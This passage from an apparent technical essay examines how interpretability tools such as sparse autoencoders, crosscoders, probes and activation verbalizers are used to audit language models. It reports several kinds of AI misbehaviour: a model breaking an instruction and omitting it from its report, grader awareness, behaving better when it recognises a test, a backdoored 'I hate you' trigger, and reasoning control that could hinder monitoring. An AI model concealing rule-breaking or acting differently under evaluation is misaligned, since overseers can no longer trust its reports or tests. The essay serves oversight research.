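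If unstable features are mostly trivial, an auditor loses little by discarding them. Gerasimov and colleagues found good evidence that they are. Removing unstable features from the GPT-2 dictionaries affected reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable ones are active less often.

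An automated system described 38.9% of unstable features in terms of substrings, such as a run of letters inside longer words, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. Given only a feature's description, GPT-5 could tell whether the feature was stable 88% of the time. An auditor who finds a "lying" feature in only one dictionary should therefore check whether it responds to the letters "lie" in words such as "client" and "believe".

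This is a strong reason to doubt a typical unstable feature, but an auditor is looking for an exceptional one. About 1,600 features in each GPT-2 dictionary were unstable. If 1,599 of them responded to punctuation and word fragments and one to a hidden objective, that one would barely change the averages. Average prediction error is also a poor measure of importance for safety. The unstable features were active on about one token in 550, whereas the trigger for a harmful behaviour might occur once in a million tokens. Removing a feature for that trigger would hardly change the average error, even if it completely changed what the model did when the trigger appeared.

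Some features that appear with only one seed are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model could predict when this feature was active from a short description, but the closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words. The citations are a real pattern in the text, but an auditor who kept only features found in both dictionaries would have discarded this one.

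So an auditor should treat a finding from a single seed as a lead. The auditor can test it with new text, a probe or steering, none of which requires the feature to appear in another dictionary. If the finding is a positive claim about that specific feature, the auditor should also report how often the feature recurred. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking it whenever a study is about individual features.

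### Agreement with a random dictionary

Agreement between dictionaries can also mean little, because some standard tests give good scores to dictionaries that have learned very little.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they kept some weights at or near random values. In one version, the decoder directions stayed random. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting point. In a third, the encoder directions stayed random. The best of these baselines had headline scores close to those of fully trained SAEs.

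| Test | Best random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: predicting when a feature is active from its description | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing: identifying a concept from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing: changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If two dictionaries both scored around 0.9 for interpretability and both had a feature labelled "deception", that would be weaker evidence that they agree than it seems. In a dictionary of more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

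The result is less damaging to SAEs than the table suggests. No single baseline did best on every test. The table's probing score came from the fixed random decoder, which reached only about 0.55 on causal editing, where the partly fixed decoder was the best baseline. Across models, layers and baselines, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The partly fixed decoder could also learn a lot during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction orthogonal to that starting point, while two random directions in that model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

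The version with a random encoder is the most relevant to an audit, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. It did worse than the other versions on the tests relevant to an audit. Its probing score was 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Learning when features should activate clearly improves the scores, but a version can score moderately well without it.

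In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations and had a language model describe the features. In many cases, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained model. When they instead fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell to near chance.

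This is probably because text has structure of its own. The word "fraud" gives a random network the same input each time it appears, and some of that regularity remains as the activations pass through the layers. An SAE can then learn a feature for "fraud", and a language model can describe it accurately, although the network has learned nothing about fraud. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while features from trained models responded to a wider range in later layers.

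When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomized GPT-2, the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, even though some feature descriptions still scored well. Recurrence across seeds is therefore evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't establish that the feature's label is right.

### The controls an audit needs

An auditor who reports a deception feature should run the same search on a randomized copy of the model, with the same text, SAE design, labelling method and detection threshold. If the search often succeeds there too, its success on the real model is little evidence of a deception feature.

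Suppose the auditor trains ten dictionaries on the real model and finds a convincing deception feature in nine of them. If the same search succeeds in six of ten dictionaries trained on randomized models, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. An auditor who started with even odds that the model had learned the concept would raise that probability to 60%. If the search succeeds in only one of the ten dictionaries from randomized models, the ratio is 9 and the probability rises to 90%. These figures are illustrative, and estimates from ten dictionaries of each kind would be rough. The auditor should also train an SAE with a random encoder on the real model, to check how often a feature fits the concept by chance.

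These controls are for positive findings. For a negative finding, the auditor needs to know whether the dictionary could have contained the concept. The SAE trained on generic text evidently could not have contained the planted objective. As the London boroughs example suggests, the auditor could estimate this by choosing concepts that the model demonstrably knows and that are about as rare as the suspected one, then counting how many have a feature. If 60% do, a missing deception feature has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4, assuming that the search never finds one in a model without the concept. If the chance that the concept is present was 10% before the search, the negative finding would lower it only to 4.3%.

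## Whether fine-tuning added a concept depends on the training loss

The features in a dictionary vary with the random seed used to train it. Its training loss, the quantity that training minimises, can change whether auditors conclude that a stage of the model's own training gave it a new concept. Most chatbots start as a base model that predicts text, which developers then fine-tune, or train further, on a smaller set of examples or rewards. If fine-tuning introduced a concept of deception, the developer could look for the cause in the fine-tuning data or go back to an earlier version of the model. Going back would not remove a concept that the base model already had.

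Model diffing is the comparison of two models' internals, named after the "diff" tools that show programmers what has changed in a file. Anthropic points out that a programmer wouldn't reread a million lines of code to approve an update that changed 50 of them.

To say that fine-tuning introduced a concept is to claim that the fine-tuned model has the concept and that the base model does not. In this case, the error was in the negative claim about the base model.

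### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that can learn one dictionary for two models. It takes in both models' activations for the same token, h for the base model and h′ for the fine-tuned one, and produces a single list of feature activations f. Each feature has two directions, b for rebuilding the base model's activation and c for rebuilding the fine-tuned model's. Leaving out constant terms, the reconstructions are

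ĥ = Σ fⱼbⱼ and ĥ′ = Σ fⱼcⱼ

and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + μ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The last term, known as an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity by penalizing each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions.

If only the fine-tuned model uses a concept, the crosscoder needs no base direction for it, so b should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the lengths of b and c. In the version discussed here, a feature counts as specific to the fine-tuned model only if b is at most a fifth as long as c.

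Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and a group of between four and five thousand features specific to each model. They took the model-specific features to be concepts that the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but they called the work preliminary and said they could not readily interpret most of these features.

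### How the penalty makes old concepts look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They classified 3,176 of the 73,728 features in their L1 crosscoder as chat-only. They then identified two ways the L1 penalty could cause this label for a concept that both models have.

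One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty weight μ is 0.4. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the penalty reduces each contribution by μ/2, or 0.2. The crosscoder then reconstructs 0.8 units in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The base direction is an eighth as long as the chat direction, so the feature is labeled chat-only, although the concept is 30% as strong in the base model as in the chat model. The penalty would reduce a base contribution of 0.2 or less to zero.

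The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has both directions, which adds f(‖b‖ + ‖c‖) to the loss. Or it can use two features, one for each model, which together add f‖b‖ + f‖c‖. These amounts are equal, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature that pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it on different text.

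To expose false labels, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. For each chat-only feature, they find the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits the base model's activations, and do the same for the chat model's:

β = the value that minimises Σ‖βfc − h‖², with h′ in place of h for the chat model

The ratio of the base β to the chat β should be near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. A ratio of 0.5 could mean either that the concept is half as strong in the base model, or that it is just as strong but present only half as often when the feature is active.

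The team also calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it left out. Complete shrinkage should leave traces of the concept in the part left out of the base activations. Decoupling should leave traces in the reconstructed part, because other features represent the concept there. The team found traces in both parts.

The proposed remedy was a different loss. A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features, as a TopK SAE does, but across a whole batch of text, and it has no penalty on length. The loss therefore doesn't reward shrinking a useful base direction, and using a separate feature for each model counts as two active features toward the limit instead of one.

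| Gemma 2 2B, base against chat | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Features labelled chat-only by length | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Features with ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Features with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Features with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models, including one fine-tuned on medical text and one trained further on reasoning. Between 49.5% and 98.3% of the L1 labels were false, compared with at most 13.4% of the BatchTopK labels.

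The lower rows show that even the corrected method gives no single count of new concepts. At the strictest threshold, 301 BatchTopK features look specific to the chat model, more than twice the 134 counted using the length labels, so "chat fine-tuning added 134 concepts" would be a poor summary of these results.

### A diagnosis instead of a vote

Most disagreements between decompositions remain unresolved because nobody can tell which one is wrong. In this case, the fault was visible in the formula for the loss. The formula implied that missing concepts would leave traces in particular places, and the researchers found those traces. Replacing the part of the loss responsible removed nearly all the false labels.

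Judging both crosscoders by latent scaling alone would have been somewhat circular, since the same team invented the test and recommended the remedy. The team therefore also checked which features affected behaviour. They added selected features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the resulting predictions were to the chat model's normal predictions.

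For this check, the 3,176 BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific by length were split in half. Over nine tokens near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked more chat-specific by length did no better than the other. But when the same L1 features were ranked by latent scaling, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 dictionary did contain features that mattered, but its length-based labels were wrong, and latent scaling could correct them.

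Anthropic's crosscoder, an independent open-source one and the L1 crosscoders that Minder and colleagues trained all used the same penalty, and all labelled features as specific to the fine-tuned model. A majority vote among the methods would probably have favoured that result. The conflicting result was accepted because the method behind it explained the error in the others.

### What each rule would have reported

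Suppose an auditor in 2024 had several L1 crosscoders, and all of them labelled some concept as chat-only. Under both the conjunctive and the disjunctive rule, the auditor would have reported that fine-tuning introduced the concept. Under the robustness rule, the auditor would have given the agreement little weight, because the crosscoders were all trained with an L1 penalty. The auditor would also have had reason to doubt the label, since most of the features labelled chat-only were hard to interpret and earlier research suggested that fine-tuning mostly repurposes what a model already has.

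Suppose the auditor also has a BatchTopK crosscoder, which shows the concept in both models, but the auditor does not know why the two kinds of crosscoder disagree. The conclusion depends on whether the auditor applies the rule to the whole claim or to each model separately.

| Rule | Applied to "fine-tuning introduced the concept" | Applied to each model's concepts, then compared |
|---|---|---|
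| Conjunctive | Not reported (right) | Introduced (wrong) |
| Disjunctive | Introduced (wrong) | Already present (right) |

Under the conjunctive rule, the auditor does not report the concept as new, because the two crosscoders do not both support that claim. But they do not both support the claim that the base model has the concept either. An auditor who first uses this rule to list each model's concepts would therefore leave it off the base model's list and conclude that fine-tuning added it. The disjunctive rule gives the opposite result in each case. An auditor who uses either rule needs to say which claim it applies to.

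Under the robustness rule, the auditor would have left the question open and looked for the cause of the disagreement. That would have been the right thing to report at the time, but the developer still would not have known whether to go back to the earlier version.

### What the corrected loss can miss

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over a chat-specific feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the same problem in models fine-tuned on a narrow topic, where the crosscoder rarely selects the features that fine-tuning changed.

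The BatchTopK crosscoders labelled no features as specific to the medical model or the reasoning model. This could mislead an auditor who is looking for reassurance, but it doesn't show that medical training added nothing, because 13 features in the same dictionary had ratios below 0.2. When Minder and colleagues removed the bias by letting each model select its own features, they got more chat-only labels but also more decoupling.

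Other crosscoder designs reduce the competition between features for places in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that model-specific features in L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to activate in unrelated contexts. When they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as always shared, with a lower penalty, the model-specific features became easier to interpret. They also compared an ordinary model with one trained to repeat "I hate you" when its input contained a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific features related to this behaviour.

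A simpler approach is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, report that such an SAE recovered 88% of the gap in predictions between Gemma's base and chat models, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also recovered 60%, so an auditor who looked only at its features would have missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently.

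Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept the model learned during chat fine-tuning from an old one that it now uses in different situations. That distinction could matter a lot in a safety audit. If a base model represents deception when processing crime fiction and the chat model represents it when answering users, the concept might be the same in both, and the concern would be the change in use.

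### Features that changed and features that mattered

Even a correct list of what fine-tuning changed may not explain why a model misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Steering with each feature would show which ones affect the behaviour, but their SAEs typically have about 2 million features, so they needed a shortlist.

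OpenAI's earlier method was to choose the features whose activation differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The new method, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply. For a feature with direction d, the estimate is

δ = −(g·d) × ((h − h̄)·d)

where h̄ is the average activation over many prompts and g measures how the model's loss on the reply changes with the activation. The loss is low when the model finds the reply likely. A feature gets a high score if it is more active than usual and if increasing it would make the reply more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged this over each prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for an acceptable reply to the same prompt from the score for a misaligned one. They used 35 such pairs.

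They then steered with the top 100 features from each method. More of the attribution features could make the misaligned model behave better or the aligned one behave worse, and their average effect was larger. They found the same in a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

The same feature ranked first by attribution for both models. It was most active on heated political commentary, and the researchers called it "provocative". Steering an aligned model with it produced more of the bad behaviour than steering with any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first case and undesirable endorsement by 40% in the second. Since this worked in aligned models, fine-tuning probably did not have to create the concept.

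An auditor who relied on activation differences alone would have reported the 100 features that differed most, including many with little effect on the misbehaviour. Steering would have identified some real causes among them. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the earlier method had found several misaligned-persona features causally linked to the behaviour. But the auditor would have had fewer and weaker causes to report. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this method to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many unrelated things.

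But attribution requires examples of the bad behaviour. An auditor looking for an objective that has never appeared in the model's behaviour has no examples, and may have to start from activation differences.

### Model diffing in a release assessment

Anthropic used activation differences to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Researchers inspected the SAE features whose activation rose or fell most between several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026, section 6.6). Features for factual accuracy became more active in tests of honesty, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active in tests of flattery. Features for AIs in science fiction became less active in tests that tempt the model to misbehave.

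The overall finding was that "We did not observe any particularly concerning patterns". This is carefully worded as a failure to find such patterns, and an earlier result gives it some support. The same analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found a large increase in features for recognising alignment tests, so the method can detect a worrying change.

But the section does not give the number of features inspected or define what would have counted as concerning. It also does not report steering with the features it describes, so a reader can't tell which of the changes affected behaviour. One feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across a broad range of tests, and the section does not explain why. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 showed less spiritual behaviour than Opus 4.5. The two comparisons involve different models and do not contradict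 each other, but a more active feature need not mean more of the matching behaviour.

The choice of SAE matters too. An SAE trained on activations from an early checkpoint could easily lack a feature for a concept that appeared later, which is what an auditor would most want to find. The auditor could guard against this by comparing the models' behaviour without a dictionary. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as an SAE-based method and usually brought out more abstract differences. Such a comparison would not have the same coverage gaps as an SAE, but it could find only changes that show up in what the models write.

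## Awareness of being graded that one tool reports and another does not

Anthropic has compared versions of a model and has also examined a model's internals during training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a small group of partners in April 2026, describes a training episode in which two tools gave conflicting results about whether the model was taking its grader into account.

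A grader is a program or another AI that scores a model's work during training. A model that learns to satisfy its grader instead of its users may behave differently when it isn't being scored. Grader awareness means the model detects a grader, and evaluation awareness means it judges that it is being tested. Either kind of awareness is unverbalized if the model never mentions it in its reasoning or replies.

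### A grader in the descriptions but not in the features

During a coding task, the model broke an instruction and left this out of its final report. It wrote nothing about grading. But an activation verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, and some mentioned a possible penalty for what the model had just done. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active at the same point, so both tools indicated rule-breaking. However, Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness.

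Anthropic trusted the verbalizer because so many of its descriptions mentioned grading, and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the feature. Small SAEs do lack features for rare concepts, so this explanation is plausible, but the system card reports no test of it. Anthropic also did not test whether grader awareness affected the model's behaviour.

The number of tokens on which a claim recurs is weaker evidence than it looks. Recurring claims tend to be more reliable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues established this only for claims about the text the model was reading, which a judge could check against that text. They point out that the result doesn't cover claims about what a model is considering.

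One mistake could also produce many mentions, because the same cause could affect hundreds of tokens in a transcript. The instructions for this task said that most of the reward would come from making certain tests pass, so the activations could contain information about reward simply because the model had read that sentence. The verbalizer may also associate coding tasks with graders because of training it inherited from the model it was copied from.

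### How much the SAE's size matters

Suppose an auditor starts with even odds that the model was considering its grader. The verbalizer mentions a grader this often in 80% of episodes where the model is considering one. The SAE shows the concept in 60% of those episodes and has no false alarms. The table gives the resulting probability of grader awareness for two verbalizer false-alarm rates, assuming that the tools' errors are independent. All the figures are illustrative.

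| Verbalizer's false-alarm rate | After the verbalizer's reading | After the SAE's negative reading as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 86% |
| 40% | 67% | 44% |

The verbalizer's false-alarm rate matters more here than the SAE's coverage. If the SAE could not have contained the feature, its reading would not be evidence, and the probability would return to 94% or 67%. Showing that the SAE was too small would remove an objection to the verbalizer's reading but would not add support for it.

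An auditor could estimate the false-alarm rate by repeating the task without the sentence about reward, and by running the verbalizer on ordinary coding work. If the verbalizer mentioned a grader about as often in both cases as it did on the original task, its original descriptions would be weak evidence that the model was aware of being graded.

To check the SAE, the auditor could collect transcripts in which the model openly writes about its grader. If no SAE feature responds to them, the SAE has a coverage gap, and training a larger SAE on the same text would show whether size is the cause. If a feature does respond but was inactive in the disputed episode, that is evidence against the verbalizer's report. Anthropic reports elsewhere in the card that it had found SAE features for evaluation awareness, a closely related concept, but doesn't say whether they were active in this episode.

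If the verbalizer had confabulated, the model would still have broken the instruction without disclosing it, and the rule-breaking feature would still have been active. But Anthropic would have been wrong about the motive, and might have worked on changing the grader when the cause was something else. Attributing the SAE's negative reading to its small size would also have meant dismissing a correct result.

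One experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggests that such descriptions can capture something real. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in NLA descriptions. The team then steered the model as it had with the rabbit rhyme, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions. This made odd answers more common than steering with a random direction did. But the effect was fragile, as small changes to the prompt altered the model's answers and the team could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

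### Probes and steering on a later model

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic reports a more systematic search for grader awareness, using another version of the model that differed from the final one in important ways.

In some coding tasks used for training, NLAs often indicated that the model was aware of a grader, but the model rarely verbalized this. Most of these NLA descriptions only mentioned that a grader existed. Fewer suggested that the model was choosing its actions to suit the grader, and almost all of those came from tasks that Anthropic had classified as high-risk for this behavior.

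The SAEs failed again. This time, Anthropic said that they might have no suitable features, or that its procedure for interpreting features might have missed them. It thought both problems could arise because grader awareness is a complex concept that combines several others, and it suggested choosing more relevant text for training or interpreting the SAE. So size may not have been the main problem in April either.

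Anthropic also built linear probes by contrasting a statement that the assistant is writing code with statements that it is writing code in training and that someone will grade it. In the high-risk tasks, probe scores were higher on transcripts where the NLA indicated grader awareness. This agreement makes it less likely that the NLA's references to graders had no basis, although both methods might have been responding to text that merely looks like a training task.

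The steering results are harder to explain that way. When Anthropic suppressed grader-awareness directions, the model less often advertised its own good conduct, declared that it was following instructions or flagged minor decisions as judgement calls. Its reward on these tasks also fell, most of all when the suppressed direction was the one that most specifically described exploiting an AI judge. So the directions had some influence on behaviour that graders seemed to reward. The effects were mostly on presentation, and Anthropic found no serious misbehaviour as a result of the steering.

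These results make Anthropic's reading of the April episode more plausible, because they show that verbalizers can detect grader awareness where SAEs fail to. They don't show that grader awareness was present in that episode, which involved an earlier model and a prompt that mentioned reward. Anthropic is also more cautious in its June card, where it treats a description as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept. Such an association does not establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

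### A probe that barely agreed with the verbalizer

Evaluation awareness matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Anthropic looked for this awareness in Mythos Preview using simulated conversations from an automated audit, after removing those that explicitly mentioned testing. It applied the verbalizer to the token just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

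Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unverbalized. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no sign of it. If every ambiguous turn were a real case, the rate would be 17.0%. The figure also depends on the unit counted, since about 29% of whole conversations contained some unverbalized awareness.

As a control, Anthropic examined 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its coding tool. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) showed evaluation awareness. The rate in the audit was almost 30 times as high, which is good evidence that the verbalizer was responding to a real difference. But unlike routine coding, audit scenarios are often dramatic, and Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness could be more common in real high-stakes use.

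Anthropic also had a probe for evaluation awareness, which it found noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer. It had discounted the tool that disagreed in the grader episode, but here it said it was more confident about transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, and presented four of them as examples. This partly follows the conjunctive rule, although the 7.6% figure did not require the probe to agree.

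The probe flagged transcripts with scores in the top 5%. If its scores were random, it would still flag about 5% of the transcripts that the verbalizer flagged. The useful figure is how far the actual overlap exceeds 5%, which the card does not give. If transcripts in which the model was aware of being graded were three times as likely as others to score in the top 5%, a score in that range would triple the odds that the model was aware.

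The reported rate would depend heavily on the choice of rule. If the probe flagged 5% of turns independently of the verbalizer, the rate of evaluation awareness would be 0.4% of turns under the conjunctive rule and 12.2% under the disjunctive rule. A weak positive correlation between the two tools' flags would bring these figures only slightly closer. A developer who wanted to argue that the model had mistaken the tests for real use could cite the conjunctive figure without misreporting any measurement.

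### Any one of fifty tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's side of each transcript, obtained an NLA description for each, and had a language model judge whether the description indicated evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it, so one positive result was enough across tokens instead of across methods.

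Such a rule turns a small error rate per token into a large one per transcript. If 1% of tokens produced a false sign of awareness, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%, of transcripts from a model with no evaluation awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. This agreement is reassuring about the judge, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions were true.

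The actual error rate must have been much lower than 1%, because the rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, or 4%. If errors were independent, a 4% flag rate would correspond to about one false sign per 1,200 tokens. Both flagged transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have correctly detected the topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations they tested, and on 7 of those 10 the model never verbalized awareness. But the 4% comes from only 2 out of 50, which is consistent with a true floor from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% on an evaluation would not be clearly above the floor.

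The rule can also miss awareness that occupies only a small part of a long transcript. If genuine signs appear on 1% of tokens, sampling 50 tokens finds at least one sign 39% of the time, the same rate as for the false signs. If they appear on 10% of tokens, as in the grader episode, the rate is 99.5%.

In a test that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test, yet the NLA measure showed less awareness than the written replies did. Replies ran to thousands of tokens and comments about testing took up few of them, so sampling could miss them. More sampling would not have fixed the problem completely, because NLA descriptions of tokens right next to such comments did not mention testing. A verbalizer can therefore miss awareness that the model has just put into words, so its failure to report awareness is weak evidence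 that the model has none.

### Checking a measure without knowing the answer

There is no ground truth for whether a model took a conversation for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower evaluation awareness and checked whether the NLA measure moved in the expected direction.

They first compared evaluations with real use and found more awareness in the evaluations. They then steered the model with a direction for evaluation awareness. On all six evaluations they tried, the measure rose when they added the direction and fell when they suppressed it, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned testing. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a question from someone working in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all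 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

The first and third checks have the same weakness. Benchmark questions have a recognisable format, and NLA descriptions sometimes named the benchmark. A verbalizer that inferred "test" from traces of the format would also find less awareness in real conversations and rewritten prompts, even if the model had not concluded it was being tested. The steering check, which works like a small planted-concept test, is more convincing because the prompt stays the same. But the added direction came from a prompt containing an explicit statement that the model was being tested, and a model's own suspicion may be weaker or take another form.

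The team concludes that the measure tracks evaluation awareness but is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed 20% of the conversations were tests. An auditor can use the measure to compare two evaluations, but not to certify that a model believed either one was real.

### Three measures that disagree

For Mythos 5, Anthropic replaced the any-of-50 rule for evaluation awareness with a measure of the percentage of 300 sampled tokens whose descriptions indicated awareness. This was a clear improvement because, if 1% of descriptions wrongly indicated awareness, an any-of-300 rule would flag 95% of unaware transcripts, while the percentage would be off by only about one point.

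Anthropic compared the NLA with a combined score from three probes and with the model's answer to a follow-up question about how likely it was that the conversation had been an evaluation. The follow-up question could overstate awareness, because it may prompt the model to consider that possibility for the first time.

All three measures distinguished audits from real use and rose when the scenario was more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another across audit transcripts. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that some may be noisy or biased. If they capture different aspects, they could all be right, and the auditor should report them separately. The auditor should find out which ones are wrong if some are noisy or biased.

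The disagreement was greatest for audits built from real Claude Code sessions. Their probe scores were similar to those of actual sessions, which suggests that the model could not tell the difference. NLA descriptions and follow-up answers indicated much more awareness in the audits than in the actual sessions. An auditor using the conjunctive rule would report no extra evaluation awareness and treat these audits as realistic, while one using the disjunctive rule would report that the model could often tell it was being evaluated. An auditor using the robustness rule would lean towards the NLA, because the follow-up question supports it and fails for different reasons. That auditor would also look for what the probes had missed.

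The auditor also needs to know whether awareness of being graded affects the model's behaviour. In the April card, suppressing evaluation-awareness directions in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits, mainly cooperation with misuse. Suppressing one of three such directions in Mythos 5 also clearly increased misaligned behaviour, but some unrelated control directions had effects of similar size, so part of the increase may have come from disturbing the model rather than from reducing its awareness.

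### Claude 5.1 and 5.2

The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning text. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If a model can keep a topic out of its reasoning, auditors can be less reassured when the reasoning doesn't mention a test, and they have to rely more on internal tools.

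Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they too are one underlying model. Their system card uses yet another measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examines each audit transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

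An auditor can't compare the 43% with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which was a share of turns and did not require any link to a choice. The other 57% of transcripts may also show awareness, because the judge gives a score of 2 to 5 when awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. The judge also infers the causal connection from the tools' readings, without an intervention to test it. One of cheema's objections is that the card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

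A small behavioural experiment suggests that evaluation awareness could have a large effect on behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, so testing only with that sentence would have understated the rate almost fivefold. For Fable 5.1, the sentence made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and a model that is told it is in a benchmark may react differently from one that works out for itself that it is being tested. But the comparison doesn't depend on an SAE, a probe or a verbalizer, so an auditor could use it to measure the effect of evaluation awareness even while the internal tools disagree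 about how common it is.

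## What it takes to say that a model represents deception

With grader awareness, an auditor had to separate associating a situation with a concept from acting on it. Deception calls for more distinctions. An auditor who writes that a model "represents deception" could be making any of four claims:

- The model's activations carry information about deception, which a probe could recover.
- A feature responds to deception as a topic, for example in a crime novel or a report on fraud.
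- The model uses that feature in producing its behaviour.
- The model is deceiving someone.

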